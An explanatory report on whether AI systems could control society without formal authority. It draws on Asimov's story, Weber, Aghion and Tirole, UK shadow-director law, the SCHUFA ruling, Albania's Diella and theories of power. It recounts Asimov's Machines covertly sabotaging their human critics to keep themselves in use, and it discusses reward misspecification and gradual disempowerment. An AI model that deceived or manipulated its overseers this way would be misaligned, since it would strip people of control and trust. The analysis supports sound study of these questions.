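# Whether AI systems could control society without formal authority, and what "taking over" would mean

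## The question and the background it needs

An artificial intelligence (AI) system can influence a society even if it owns nothing, holds no office and has no right to give orders, because those with property and authority may come to act as it suggests. People disagree about whether such influence could ever amount to control, and about what to call it if it did.

Isaac Asimov explored this idea before the technology existed, in "The Evitable Conflict", the last story in *I, Robot* (1950). In the story, four computers called the Machines plan the world economy of 2052, one for each region. People still fill every post. A World Co-ordinator, Stephen Byerley, presides over four Vice-Co-ordinators, and managers run the mines and factories. The Machines work out how much steel to make or where to build a plant, and Byerley remarks that they cannot enforce their answers. Officials follow them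 anyway because the answers are good, and unemployment, famine and war have ended. The Vice-Co-ordinator in Shanghai describes his job as largely a sinecure. His colleague in the Tropics sums up the daily routine as "We do what it says", though he thinks of the Machine as a labour-saving convenience that his region could manage without.

Then small things go wrong. World Steel overproduces by 20,000 long tons, a canal in Mexico falls two months behind, and the mercury mines at Almaden in Spain miss their output. Byerley finds that men connected with each failure belong to the Society for Humanity, whose members dislike taking direction from computers. He concludes that they have been trying to discredit the Machines by ignoring their answers, and he plans to outlaw the Society.

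Susan Calvin, a specialist in robot behaviour, tells him that the plan will run into trouble at every turn. She argues that disobedience cannot explain the failures, because when an executive departs from an answer, the Machine uses that as data and adjusts its next answer so that his usual disobedience leads to the right result. She says the Machines caused the failures themselves. Their basic rule forbids them to let humanity come to harm, and losing the Machines would do humanity great harm, so they give their opponents answers just bad enough to make them lose their posts. The canal engineer resigns, the mine's owners sell up, and a factory manager whom the Machine failed to warn about a competitor ends up working for that competitor.

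Calvin admits that this is a guess, and most of the facts fit Byerley's theory about as well. One detail favours Calvin's theory. The canal engineer insisted that he had followed the Machine faithfully and that it had given a different answer the first time, though his superior took that for an excuse. Nobody can settle the question by inspecting the Machines, because they were designed over ten rounds in which each computing brain helped calculate a more complicated one, and no human can check the result.

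The story is useful because it separates three kinds of power. Formal authority is the recognised right to decide, which a person or body holds through office, law or contract. Byerley and his deputies have all of it. Economic dominance means producing, earning or owning most of what an economy depends on. In the story the Northern Region has it, and Europe's Vice-Co-ordinator calls her own region an appendage of the North. Practical control is the ability to determine what happens, whoever has the right to decide. If Calvin is right, the Machines have practical control, though they hold no office and own no shares.

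Asimov also includes arguments for the other side. Hiram Mackenzie, the Vice-Co-ordinator for the North, holds that the Machine is only a tool. People still have to think of the right questions and supply knowledge that nobody has put into numbers, such as what an experienced cotton buyer feels in a tuft pulled from a bale. This defence is weaker than it looks, because a person who chooses the question doesn't necessarily choose the answer. Calvin makes a stronger argument near the end of the story. When Byerley protests that mankind has lost its say in its future, she answers that it never had one, because it was always at the mercy of weather, war and economic forces that it did not understand. If that were true, a machine could hardly take control away from people. Anyone who claims that control has passed to AI therefore needs to say how much of it people had before.

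The story is not evidence about real AI, because Asimov chose to make his Machines almost infallible and chose how they came to behave as they do. A magazine essay comparing the story with AI today describes his Three Laws of Robotics as ethical principles written into the foundational programming of every robot (Deseret News, 2026). Developers do not build present-day AI systems that way.

### How a model comes to behave as it does

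In conventional software, a programmer writes the rules. A bank's programmer might write a rule to refuse any loan whose repayments exceed a third of the applicant's income. Anyone who can read the code can find that rule, ask who wrote it and change it.

A trained AI model contains no such line. The language models behind products like ChatGPT are very large mathematical functions. They take in text as numbers, transform those numbers using billions of adjustable values (the weights), and output a probability for each word or word fragment that might come next. The weights start as random values. Developers then run training software over an enormous body of text, and at each point the software compares the model's prediction with the word that actually follows.

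Suppose the text reads "The committee approved the budget", and after the first four words the model gives "budget" a probability of 0.20. The software scores the error as the negative natural logarithm of that probability, which is about 1.61. For every weight, it calculates which direction of change would lower the score, then moves the weight a very small step that way. If the probability of "budget" rises to 0.25, the score falls to about 1.39. Each update is θ ← θ − η∇L(θ), where θ is the weights, L is the error score and η sets the size of the step. After training on trillions of words, the result is a function that continues text fluently and has learned a great deal of grammar, fact and reasoning that nobody entered by hand.

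At this stage the model only continues text, so developers train it further to answer questions. People or other models rate its answers, and the software adjusts the weights to make answers like the better-rated ones more likely. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts a task many times, a scoring procedure marks the attempts, and the software makes attempts like the successful ones more likely. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relays reporting by MIT Technology Review, credits this method with the gains in coding and mathematics, where a computer can check a solution automatically. The method is harder to apply where success is hard to define or takes a long time to become clear, as in choosing a direction for research.

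So developers shape the model's behaviour indirectly, by choosing the examples and the scoring. They also give it written instructions in ordinary language, but how it responds depends on its weights too. It is less obvious what "programming" means for such a system than for the loan rule.

The indirectness is also why researchers worry about alignment, the match between what an AI system pursues and what the people it serves want. A system "pursues" a result, in this sense, if its outputs consistently push towards it, whether or not the system has any inner wish. Misalignment can arise when the score measures the wrong thing. For example, a procedure that rewards code for passing a set of tests will also reward code that passes the tests and does nothing else useful. Misalignment can also arise when a model encounters situations unlike those in its training.

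Alignment and control are separate, though. In the story, Calvin believes the Machines serve humanity's good as their makers intended, but Byerley is still horrified that they are in control. A system could also be badly misaligned and control nothing, because no one acts on its output.

### Agents, and the people around a model

A model on its own turns input into output and stops. An AI agent is a system that carries out tasks over many steps, taking actions as well as answering. Usually, ordinary software runs the model in a loop. The software gives the model a task and a list of actions it may take, such as searching files, running a program or sending an email. The model's output names one of those actions, the software performs it and feeds the result back in, and this repeats until the task is done or someone stops it. The model can take only the actions the software allows, though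 these can be extensive.

Several parties stand between a model and its effects. Suppose a town's housing office uses a model to rank applications for flats. The company that trained the model is its developer, which decides what the model should refuse to do and can alter or withdraw it. The housing office is an operator, meaning a person or organisation that runs an AI system or acts on its output. The office sets the instructions and decides what to do with the ranking. A clerk who types in a question is a user, and a clerk who then offers the flat to the first person on the list is also acting as an operator. The applicants have none of these roles, although the ranking may determine where they live.

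The developer, the office and the clerk all have rights that the model lacks, and on paper any of them could overrule it. But the office may also connect the model to its mail system and let an agent send out the offers. The office would then keep all of its formal authority, but a person would look at a decision only when somebody complained.

### How far people use AI in late 2026

OpenAI announced on 31 August 2026 that ChatGPT had more than 1 billion weekly users (*A milestone in expanding access to AI*). By early December it put the figure above 1.2 billion, more than 100 million of them paying, according to DoNews' *ChatGPT AI 周活用户超 12 亿，付费用户超过 1 亿*, a Chinese news item that relays Bloomberg. OpenAI also says it has more than two million business customers, according to an Agence France-Presse report on CTV News.

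The number of users does not show how much weight they give to the answers, but OpenAI's August announcement gives some indication. In it, the company says that ChatGPT can help people who are choosing business software or looking for a job "frame the decision, establish criteria, understand alternatives". OpenAI was selling advertising space at the time, so it had a strong reason to stress that people use ChatGPT when they are about to make a choice, though it also states that advertisements do not influence the answers. Still, framing a decision and setting its criteria is much of what a senior adviser does.

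Far fewer people use agents, but the number is growing quickly. The Next Web's *OpenAI's agents hit 10 million users as ChatGPT Work push accelerates* (2026) reported in July that OpenAI's two agent products, one for coding and one for general office work, had passed 10 million weekly users. The office product was then less than two weeks old.

The standard measure of what agents can do comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines an agent's time horizon as the length of task it is expected to complete with a given reliability, where length is the time a human expert needs. An agent with a 50% horizon of 40 hours would succeed about half the time on tasks that take an expert 40 hours, though the agent itself may need much less time. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), drawing on The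 Information, reports that recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this length doubles every 3.6 months, which is a tenfold increase per year.

METR's researchers published their latest results on 20 November in a post titled *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). The full title adds that these capabilities are also getting harder to measure. Newsroom America reports that when the models were asked to design new evaluations of AI in the same round of tests, they produced none that METR's staff considered useful. They also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Deciding what a town should build is probably closer to these tasks than to fixing a software fault. The models' weak judgment limits the quality of their advice, but people can still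 follow poor advice.

The companies that build AI rely on it more heavily than most. Claude, Anthropic's model, writes more than 80% of the new production code that the company merges, according to *80% Code Used In Claude Is Written By Claude, Claims Anthopic* (Ghosh, 2026). *Google Says AI Generated 75% of Its New Code* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports a statement by Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, that AI generated 75% of the company's new code in April, up from 50% the previous autumn. By comparison, the same article cites a survey by the software company Sonar, whose respondents estimated that AI had generated or significantly assisted 42% of the code they contributed in 2025. Anthropic also says that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development work, according to a September report, *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work* (Campbell, 2026).

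Google's engineers approve the code that AI generates, so they still have the right to decide. How much they decide in practice depends on how closely they read the code and how often they send it back, and the percentage of lines written by AI doesn't measure either.

Deseret News lists AI that screens job applicants, manages supply chains, detects financial fraud and sets grocery prices, and suggests that the economy could no longer run without computers. That may well be true, but it would show only that the economy depends on them. A city also depends on its water mains, which do not govern it. Dependence becomes control only if the system's outputs influence which outcome occurs.

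These concerns have recently moved from specialist writing into the general press. In October, CBS News' *The AI doom scenario you've never heard of* described "gradual disempowerment", the possibility that people lose the ability to shape their lives or their society's course as AI replaces them in many small steps, without any seizure of power. In November, AI executives argued in public over whether humanity should hand over control willingly. On 1 December, Marshall (2026) warned in the Time essay *The AI Debate About Human Sovereignty* that key decisions across global society could soon pass from humans to machines.

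This report is about whether control of a society can pass to an AI system that has no formal authority and, if it can, when that would count as a "takeover".

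## Formal authority, and why it can differ from who decides

Formal authority, the recognised right to decide, lasts only as long as people recognise it. The German sociologist Max Weber built his account of government on this point in *Economy and Society* (1922). He treated authority as the likelihood that a particular group will obey a command, and he sorted its forms by people's reasons for thinking the command legitimate. They may obey because the ruler's family has always ruled, or because they are devoted to an exceptional leader. Under legal authority, which Weber thought typical of the modern state, they obey because the order was given under properly enacted rules. The right to give orders then belongs to the office, so a tax inspector who retires can no longer demand anyone's accounts.

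This suggests testing who has formal authority over a decision by finding the rule that makes it valid and seeing whose signature or vote that rule requires. An AI system fails this test even where no human reviews the individual case. Since 2017, German administrative law has let agencies issue some decisions entirely by machine, if a specific legal provision allows it and the decision involves no discretion. Such a decision is still the agency's, and a citizen who objects takes the agency to court.

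Weber also explained why the person with the right to decide may not decide much. A modern administration runs on files and specialist training, and its political master is an amateur dealing with experts. Weber thought this was true of kings, elected presidents and parliaments, and even of a whole people voting by referendum. Officials increase their advantage by keeping their knowledge secret. Weber's example was Frederick the Great, the eighteenth-century king of Prussia, whose decrees on abolishing serfdom had no effect because his officials ignored them as an amateur's passing ideas.

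He rejected the idea that being indispensable puts someone in charge. If it did, he pointed out, slaves would have ruled every society that lived off their work. He also thought that private businesses often know more about their own field than the officials who regulate them, since a mistake can ruin a firm. The expert's power over the master therefore depends on the master having no other source of advice. A minister who can get a second opinion from someone with different interests is much harder to lead.

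### Rulers who did not rule

Frederick lost particular battles with his officials. In Japan and in the Frankish kingdom, office and control came apart for generations.

In 1192 the Japanese imperial court gave Minamoto no Yoritomo, who had won a civil war, the title of shogun, or supreme military commander. Apart from a brief imperial restoration in the 1330s, military rulers dominated the country from then until 1868. The emperors stayed in Kyoto, where they performed rites and conferred titles. In 1615 the Tokugawa shoguns issued a code for the court, and its first rule was that the emperor should devote himself to learning.

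The shoguns soon lost their power in the same way. From the early thirteenth century the Hōjō family governed as regents for the shoguns and brought in children from noble families in Kyoto to serve as shogun. In 1250 the emperor was about seven years old and the shogun about ten, and the regent, Hōjō Tokiyori, ran the military government.

The throne survived because the military rulers needed it. The emperor's appointment made a shogun more than the strongest warlord of the moment, and no warlord could copy the imperial family's claim to descend from the sun goddess. When the retired emperor Go-Toba went to war against the Hōjō in 1221 and lost, the victors exiled him and removed the reigning emperor. They still wanted an emperor, so they put another member of the same family on the throne.

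The emperor's unused authority was also useful to other people. In 1868 opponents of the shogunate overthrew it in the name of the emperor Meiji, who was 15. They did most of the governing afterwards, so it is doubtful how much control the throne regained along with the right to rule.

The Frankish kingdom covered much of what is now France, Belgium and western Germany, and its kings came from the Merovingian family. The mayor of the palace was at first the head of the royal household, but came to control access to the king, grants of land and eventually the army. After a victory at Tertry in 687, one family of mayors dominated the kingdom. Einhard, who wrote a life of Charlemagne in the early ninth century, describes the last Merovingians as long-haired kings who travelled by ox cart and recited memorised answers to ambassadors.

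Einhard served the family that had deposed the Merovingian kings, so he had good reason to make them look ridiculous. Surviving court records show Childebert III, king from 694 to 711, giving judgments against the mayor's own relatives, which a puppet would be unlikely to do. By 737, however, the kings really were weak. When Theuderic IV died that year, the mayor Charles Martel left the throne empty and ruled until his own death in 741.

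Charles's sons then faced revolts, and in 743 they made another Merovingian, Childeric III, king because their position was too insecure to rule without one. Taking the title themselves would have been dangerous. Grimoald, a mayor in the previous century, had put his own son on a Frankish throne and was killed for it. Before Charles's son Pippin deposed Childeric in 751, he asked the pope whether it was right for a king to have no power. According to the Frankish royal annals, the pope answered that it was better for the man who held the power to be called king. With the pope's approval as a new source of legitimacy, Pippin no longer needed a Merovingian king.

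In both countries, the powerless office lasted because it gave the real rulers a legitimacy they could not create themselves, and because it was easy to keep. An organisation that runs on AI output has a similar reason to keep the human signature, since the signature makes the act valid. The fact that ministers still sign and parliaments still vote is therefore weak evidence about who decides.

One weakness of the comparison is that shoguns and mayors of the palace had armies. Their cases show that someone can hold an office without holding its power, but not that advice alone could bring this about.

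### How an adviser comes to decide

In "Formal and Real Authority in Organizations" (1997), the economists Philippe Aghion and Jean Tirole explained how an adviser without formal authority could in effect decide, without force or deceit. In their model, a principal, such as a minister, has the right to choose one of several projects, while an agent, such as an official, can only recommend one. The projects look alike until someone investigates, and some are so bad that choosing without investigating would be worse than doing nothing.

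The principal and the agent each investigate the projects, and learn what they are worth with probability E and e respectively. Each can raise their own probability by working harder, but dislikes the extra effort. If the principal is informed, she picks her favourite project, which is worth B to her. If only the agent is informed, it recommends its own favourite, which is worth αB to her. Here α is a number between 0 and 1 that measures how closely their interests agree. She approves the recommendation because doing nothing is worth zero to her. If neither is informed, no project goes ahead.

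The agent's recommendation therefore settles the matter whenever the principal is uninformed and the agent is informed, which has probability (1 − E)e. Aghion and Tirole call this effective control over decisions "real authority", as opposed to the right to decide. Suppose a minister's department gets a much better adviser and the minister checks much less:

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Principal is informed (E) | 0.80 | 0.10 |
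| Agent is informed (e) | 0.50 | 0.95 |
| Principal's own choice goes ahead: E | 0.80 | 0.10 |
| Agent's proposal goes ahead: (1 − E)e | 0.10 | 0.855 |
| Nothing happens: (1 − E)(1 − e) | 0.10 | 0.045 |

The agent's real authority rises from 0.10 to 0.855 although nobody has changed a rule. The minister could still refuse any proposal.

It may be sensible for her to let this happen. Her expected payoff is EB + (1 − E)eαB, minus the cost of investigating. Being informed gets her B, where she would otherwise expect eαB, so raising E is worth (1 − αe)B per unit to her. The better the agent, the less she gains by checking. With α at 0.8, raising e from 0.5 to 0.95 cuts that gain from 0.6B to 0.24B.

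How far she then cuts back depends on her costs. If the cost of investigating rises with the square of E, and her best choice was 0.8 before, it is now 0.32. The agent's real authority rises from 0.10 to about 0.65. Her own payoff, after costs, rises from 0.64B to about 0.80B, so she is better off with less control. For E to fall to 0.1 by this route alone, α would have to be about 0.99. If α is lower and E still falls to 0.1, something else must also have changed. For example, the proposals may have become harder to check.

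Less checking also encourages human agents to work harder, because they gain more from investigating when the principal is less likely to overrule them. Aghion and Tirole point out that a principal may even want to be overloaded with other duties, because that makes her promise not to interfere believable.

Some of Aghion and Tirole's assumptions fit AI badly. An uninformed agent in their model has nothing to propose, but a language model will usually make a recommendation even when it has little information. They also assume that the principal knows α. Someone who relies on an AI system has to guess how well it is aligned from the outputs they have checked, and the unchecked ones may be different. If α could be negative, approving a proposal blindly might be worse than doing nothing, and the argument for not checking would no longer hold.

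The model also covers a single decision, with a fixed cost of checking. But an office that approves proposals unread for ten years will probably lose the people who could have judged them, which makes checking more expensive. The model also has only one principal, while thousands of offices may consult the same AI system. Each office could be right that checking isn't worth the money, yet a slant too small to matter in any one of them could shift results across a whole country.

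The agent in Aghion and Tirole's model has preferences, while an AI system may have none. This apparent mismatch matters less because (1 − E)e only gives how often the recommendation settles the outcome, whatever produced the recommendation. The recommendation could reflect the preferences of the developer who trained the system or of the office that wrote its instructions, or an accident of training that nobody chose. How often officials actually approve machine output unchecked has to be measured by experiment.

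### Tests that look behind the title

Lawmakers faced this problem long before AI, because people who want to run a company without a director's legal duties can stay off the board and tell its members what to do. Section 251 of the United Kingdom's Companies Act 2006 therefore defines a "shadow director" as a person whose directions or instructions the directors are "accustomed to act" on. Shadow directors owe the company a director's general duties, so far as those duties can apply to them.

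The wording requires a habit of obedience, so a single instance is not enough. In *Secretary of State for Trade and Industry v Deverell* (2000), which concerned the same definition in the law on disqualifying directors, the Court of Appeal read the rest of the definition broadly. It held that advice can count as a direction and that nobody has to prove the board had surrendered its own judgment. The judges were looking for real influence over the company's affairs.

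Under an exception in section 251, a person does not become a shadow director merely because the directors act on advice they give in a professional capacity. A board may always follow its solicitor's advice for twenty years without making the solicitor a shadow director. The exception makes sense, since few professionals would advise a company if doing so made them liable as directors. But it also means an adviser can have a great deal of practical control without the statute treating it as control.

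The Court of Justice of the European Union went further in its SCHUFA ruling of December 2023 (case C-634/21). SCHUFA is a German company that scores how likely people are to repay their debts. A lender had refused a woman a loan after receiving her score, and SCHUFA would not tell her in detail how it had calculated the score. SCHUFA argued that it only supplied information and that its customers made the decisions.

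The case concerned Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation, the EU's main privacy law. Article 22 gives people a right, with some exceptions, not to be subject to a decision that is based solely on automated processing and has legal or similarly serious effects on them. The judges held that producing the score is itself such a decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it when choosing whether to make a contract. The German court that referred the case had found that lenders almost always refused applicants whose scores were too low.

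The judges were also worried about a gap in protection. If only the lender's refusal counted as the decision, the applicant could demand an explanation from a bank that didn't know how the score worked, while the company that did know would have no duty to give her one. They did not define "strongly" or give a percentage. Even so, their question was close to Aghion and Tirole's, since both concern how often the recommendation settles the result.

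Neither test could make an AI system responsible. A shadow director has to be a person, which in British statutes includes companies but not software. The EU regulation places its duties on whoever determines why and how personal data are processed, which again means a person, a company or a public body. In SCHUFA's case, the judges treated a calculation as the decision and held the company answerable for it.

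Applying either test to AI means looking for someone behind the system. A majority shareholder who writes an AI system's instructions is probably instructing the board indirectly if the board habitually does what the system recommends. The developer of a general-purpose model is a much less likely shadow director, since it usually doesn't know the company exists. A consultancy that passes on a model's output as its own advice might come under the exception for professionals.

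SCHUFA's "draws strongly" test works better for a system that nobody is deliberately steering, because it doesn't require anyone to have given instructions. But it covers only decisions about individuals. Article 22 would not apply if a finance ministry drew just as strongly on a model to set the national budget.

### Diella, the minister without an office

The reverse case is Diella, an Albanian AI system with a minister's title. It began in January 2025 as a chatbot on the government's online services portal. That September, Prime Minister Edi Rama presented it as the world's first AI minister and promised that public tenders would be "100% incorruptible", according to DW's *Edi Rama wants you to trust Diella, Albania's AI minister* (2025).

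Diella's role is more modest in the legal documents. Euronews Albania's *President Begaj Decrees 16 Ministers of the Rama 4 Government* quotes Article 2 of the decree that made Rama prime minister, which gives him responsibility for the "establishment and functioning" of the Diella ministry. The Albanian Government's list of the cabinet as it took the oath names sixteen ministers after Rama and mentions Diella only in the entry describing his duties. DW adds that Article 100 of the constitution requires every cabinet member to be a natural person. When journalists asked President Bajram Begaj whether the arrangement broke the constitution, he avoided calling Diella's role a ministerial post, Courthouse News reported. By the signature test, Rama holds the formal authority.

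Diella didn't have practical control either. In February 2026, *World's first virtual minister in court in Albania* (Shehu, 2026) described it as still a chatbot operating within defined parameters. Anila Bisha, an actor, brought the court case. She had let the government use her face and voice for the portal's assistant for one year, but says nobody told her the assistant would become a minister. She is seeking €1 million and, according to *Albania's AI Minister Diella Sued by Actor Over Image Use* (Tirana Times, 2026), also asked the court to block Diella as a minister. The government calls the claim baseless.

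A more serious problem concerns the people who run the system. IntelliNews' *Agency behind Albania's AI minister faces corruption investigation* (2026) reports that prosecutors accuse senior officials at AKSHI, the state agency that developed Diella, of rigging tenders for a criminal group in return for kickbacks, and that authorities have ordered the seizure of more than €40 million in assets linked to the alleged scheme. The investigation was still open in August, and Diella's development was not among the suspect tenders. ABC Color's *Escándalo de corrupción salpica a Diella, la ministra creada con IA* (2026) noted the irony on Diella's first anniversary in September.

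The case matters here even if every accused official is innocent, because whoever chooses the data and instructions for a system that evaluates bids can influence who wins. If software replaced the official who scores bids by hand, the officials who configure it would still have that influence, and outsiders might find it harder to see. Tirana Times reports that Rama joked at a conference in Berlin that Diella was his daughter and "very loyal to her father".

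In late 2026 Diella still had its title, but most of its promised work had not been done. On 17 November it presented a new model of centralised procurement in a video message, and JavaNews' *Më pak burokraci* (2026) called it a minister. *Prokurimet publike me asistent të ri virtual* (Kokonozi, 2026) reports that a second virtual assistant, Gjoni, is to join it soon. But according to the Media and Information Agency's *Modeli i ri i Prokurimit të Përqendruar*, Rama said at the presentation that the government was only now ready to start building the new electronic procurement system. The agency's text also states that decision-making will remain human.

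Albania's economy minister, Delina Ibrahimaj, wants AI in the procurement process by autumn of next year, presumably 2027, according to the Media and Information Agency's *Inteligjenca artificiale në prokurimet publike, ministrja Ibrahimaj*. Brojka (2026) argues in *AI in Public Procurement in Albania* that the government does not yet have the legal, institutional and technical foundations its ambition requires.

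The plans could give Diella more influence than its title did. Rama said that it would supervise the drafting of technical specifications, the calculation of spending limits and the evaluation of bids. A specification can exclude a bidder before anyone compares prices. In another speech, published by the Albanian Government, he said that the competent commission would still make the final decision, using the information Diella provides, and that anyone could review the process by hand.

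That would put the commission in the position of Aghion and Tirole's principal. Good records would make checking easier, but somebody would still have to do it. If the members regularly worked through the bids themselves and sometimes chose a different winner, they would be deciding. If they only signed, a losing company could not rely on a rule like Article 22, because that rule protects people, not companies.

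## What practical control is and how to test for it

If Albania's procurement commission signed every evaluation that Diella produced, the signatures alone would not show whether its members were following the software or would have reached the same conclusions without it. Testing for practical control therefore means finding out what people would have decided without the AI system. Political scientists faced the same difficulty in the mid-twentieth century, when they argued about who really ran American cities.

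### Three accounts of power

In "The Concept of Power" (1957), the political scientist Robert Dahl proposed that A has power over B to the extent that A can get B to do something B would not otherwise do. He measured this as the difference between the probability that B does it when A intervenes and the probability that B does it when A does not. Suppose a caseworker grants 80% of one kind of benefit claim when left to herself, but only 30% of similar claims when a fraud-detection system flags them. By Dahl's measure, the flag has a power of 0.5 over her decision.

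Dahl tried to rank United States senators by power, comparing how the Senate voted when each of them supported or opposed a measure. He saw that a senator who predicted which side would win and then joined it, whom he called a chameleon, would look as powerful as the Senate's leaders. An AI model could look powerful for the same reason, since training on people's past decisions makes it good at predicting what they would have decided anyway.

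Dahl's method also requires a decision to study. Peter Bachrach and Morton Baratz objected in "Two Faces of Power" (1962) that powerful people often stop a decision from arising, by supporting customs and procedures that keep awkward issues out of debate. They described a professor who resolves to attack a university policy at the next faculty meeting. He then stays silent, perhaps because he fears colleagues will think him disloyal, so the minutes would record no disagreement.

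An AI system can narrow the agenda without anyone being afraid. Suppose a council asks a model to shortlist five of forty possible sites for a school. The councillors debate the five and vote freely, and they may reject the model's favourite. Someone who studied only the votes might conclude that the model had no influence, although it had eliminated thirty-five sites before the debate began. Bachrach and Baratz were writing about people who protect their own interests. A model may have no such interests, but its shortlist still limits what the council can choose.

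Both methods depend on finding someone who wants a different outcome, even if that person keeps quiet. Steven Lukes argued in *Power: A Radical View* (1974) that the most effective power prevents disagreement from forming by shaping what people want. Suppose parents in the same town have for years discussed their children's education with one AI assistant, whose answers tend to favour large schools. When the council consults them, they ask for a large school. The council has considered every site and the parents get what they asked for, so neither Dahl's method nor Bachrach and Baratz's would reveal any power at work.

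Teachers, friends and books also change what people want, so Lukes reserved the word "power" for influence that goes against people's real interests, which he identified with what they would choose if they could judge for themselves. It is hard to establish what they would choose, and an observer may substitute their own preferences. Comparison helps a little. Lukes drew on Matthew Crenson's study of two neighbouring steel towns in Indiana. East Chicago introduced air pollution controls in 1949, while Gary, where U.S. Steel dominated, waited until 1962. Crenson thought the company's reputation had been enough to keep the issue from coming up. The towns differed in other ways, but East Chicago gives some idea of what people in Gary might have demanded.

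### Control as setting and reaching goals

These accounts all concern one party's power over another. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) instead defines control as the ability to set plausibly attainable goals and reliably achieve them. Goals that would come about anyway don't count, so nobody controls the sunrise. Luck doesn't count either, so a person who wins the lottery without cheating didn't control the result.

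Control in this sense has four requirements:

- **Goal-setting.** Whoever is in control must be able to set goals and change them when circumstances change. A deadlocked parliament can't do this.
- **A working control loop.** They need to observe the situation, decide, act and then observe again. A bus company that plans its routes using only data from its timetable app will miss many elderly passengers, who don't use the app.
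- **Enough variety of response.** The cyberneticist W. Ross Ashby called this requisite variety. A heating system that copes with an ordinary winter may fail in a blizzard because it has no response strong enough.
- **Aligned sub-goals.** The people and systems doing the work must pursue goals that serve the larger one. If a driver steals the parcels, the driver may be in full control of the truck, but the delivery company has lost control of its deliveries.

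Any of these can fail without anyone else taking over. Chin and colleagues give the example of courts swamped with fake evidence that people generated with AI, and journals swamped with fake submissions. A court with too much evidence to check can no longer reliably reach the right verdict, even though no AI system is deciding its cases. Much writing on AI treats "loss of control" as a failure to restrain an AI system, but people can also lose control without any AI gaining it, and anyone who looks only for an AI in charge would miss such cases.

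The definition can also be used to answer Susan Calvin, who says in Asimov's story that mankind never had any say in its future. Chin and colleagues hold that nobody has absolute control, and that control depends on who is trying to achieve what. A shepherd with a dog can move a flock without directing every sheep. People in Calvin's world may never have controlled the business cycle, but a town could still decide to dig a canal and then dig it. It is therefore more useful to ask which people can no longer reach which goals.

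Chin and colleagues leave the meaning of "plausibly" and "reliably" to the context, so two observers could disagree about whether the same council is in control. Lukes's point is a more serious problem for their definition. The parents who came to want a large school set a goal and reached it, so by this definition they seem to be in control. Chin and colleagues do count it as a failure when someone's new goals threaten their more important ones, as when extremist videos lead a person to quit a job and join an extremist group. But if the most important goals have changed too, the definition provides no standard for judging the change.

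### Separating influence from agreement

The most direct way to test whether decisions follow a system's advice is to randomize the advice. Suppose an official decides applications using software that recommends approval or refusal by coin toss, regardless of what it had calculated. If she approves 75% of the applications it recommends approving and 25% of those it recommends refusing, the advice has changed her approval rate by 50 percentage points. Independent agreement between her and the software can't explain the difference, because the coin toss is unrelated to the merits of the applications.

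This gap measures the system's capacity to steer, meaning how far outcomes would change if its output changed. It can differ greatly from the share of recommendations that people accept. Suppose an official would agree with the system in 90 of 100 cases without seeing its recommendations. In the other ten, she would decide differently on her own, but she yields to the recommendation in five. She then accepts 95 recommendations, although the system has changed only five decisions.

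If the system reversed all its recommendations and she still yielded in half of the cases where she disagreed, she would disagree in 90 cases and yield in 45. The five decisions that the system had previously changed would also go back to what she would have decided alone, so 50 of the 100 decisions would come out differently. In general, if she agrees unaided with probability a and yields with probability y when she disagrees, the rate of acceptance is a + (1 − a)y, the share of decisions changed is (1 − a)y, and the capacity to steer is y.

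Three officials with the same rate of acceptance can therefore be in quite different positions:

| | Agrees unaided | Yields when she disagrees | Accepts | Decisions changed | Capacity to steer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent official | 95% | 0% | 95% | 0% | 0% |
| Official in the example | 90% | 50% | 95% | 5% | 50% |
| Deferential official | 50% | 90% | 95% | 45% | 90% |

A log of accepted recommendations could not tell these officials apart. With the independent official, the system is Dahl's chameleon.

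The share of decisions a system has changed is also a poor guide to the risk. The system in the example has made little difference so far because it mostly recommends what the official would have done anyway. If a new version or instruction changed its recommendations, far more of her decisions could change, even if she trusted it no more than she does now.

However, the 50% figure assumes that the official is equally likely to yield whether the advice is debatable or absurd, which is doubtful. Her ten disagreements with the system are probably all in difficult cases, and she might behave differently if it recommended refusing an applicant who plainly qualified.

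Suppose 20 of the 100 cases are difficult and 80 are clear. She disagrees with the system in ten of the difficult cases and yields in half of those, as before, but she would accept plainly wrong advice in only 5% of the clear ones. Reversing every recommendation would change ten decisions in the difficult cases and four in the clear ones, so the capacity to steer falls from 50% to 14%. Even that would not last, because she would soon stop consulting a system that gave absurd recommendations in 80 of every 100 cases.

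A change limited to the difficult cases would be much harder to notice. If the system reversed its advice only in those 20, ten decisions would still change. The official would now disagree with it in the ten difficult cases where she used to agree, and agree in the other ten. The number of disagreements would stay the same, so she would still accept 95% of the advice. Visibly bad advice would therefore destroy most of the system's ability to steer decisions, but a bias in cases that could reasonably go either way might last for a long time.

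How long practical control lasts depends partly on how soon mistakes become apparent. A bank learns within months or years that it has lent to the wrong people. A council that builds a school in the wrong place may not find out for decades, and it will never see how the other sites would have turned out.

Applicants could lose their benefits if researchers gave random advice in real cases, so researchers would usually have to use closed files or invented cases, which officials may check more or less carefully than live ones. The test can also extend beyond final decisions. Researchers could measure power over the agenda by randomising which sites appear on the council's shortlist. Measuring how assistants shape what people want would be slow and expensive, because researchers would have to assign people at random to different assistants and see what they wanted years later.

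### Performative power

Computer scientists have put the same idea into a formula. Hardt, Jagadeesan and Mendler-Dünner (2022), in *Performative Power*, set out to measure how far a company that runs an algorithm can change the behaviour of the people who use it. Their work grew out of research on predictions that change what they predict. They define performative power as

P = sup_{f ∈ F} (1/|U|) Σ_{u ∈ U} E[dist(z(u), z_f(u))]

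U is the group of people, and |U| is the number of people in it. F is the set of changes that the company could make to its algorithm. For each person u, z(u) is their behaviour now, and z_f(u) is what it would be if the company made change f. The function dist measures how far apart the two are, and E averages over chance. "Sup" picks out the change with the largest effect. Performative power is therefore how much people's behaviour would shift, on average, if the company made the available change that would shift it most. *Performative Prediction* (2023), a survey of the field, gives the example of a navigation platform, whose performative power is how much it could alter traffic by changing the predictions it publishes.

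The formula also applies to the official if we replace the people with her cases and set the distance between approval and refusal to 1. If F includes reversing every recommendation, P is 0.5 under the simple assumption and 0.14 under the more realistic one. If F includes only changes to the 20 difficult cases, P is 0.10. P therefore depends heavily on which changes the investigator includes in F, a choice Hardt and colleagues leave open.

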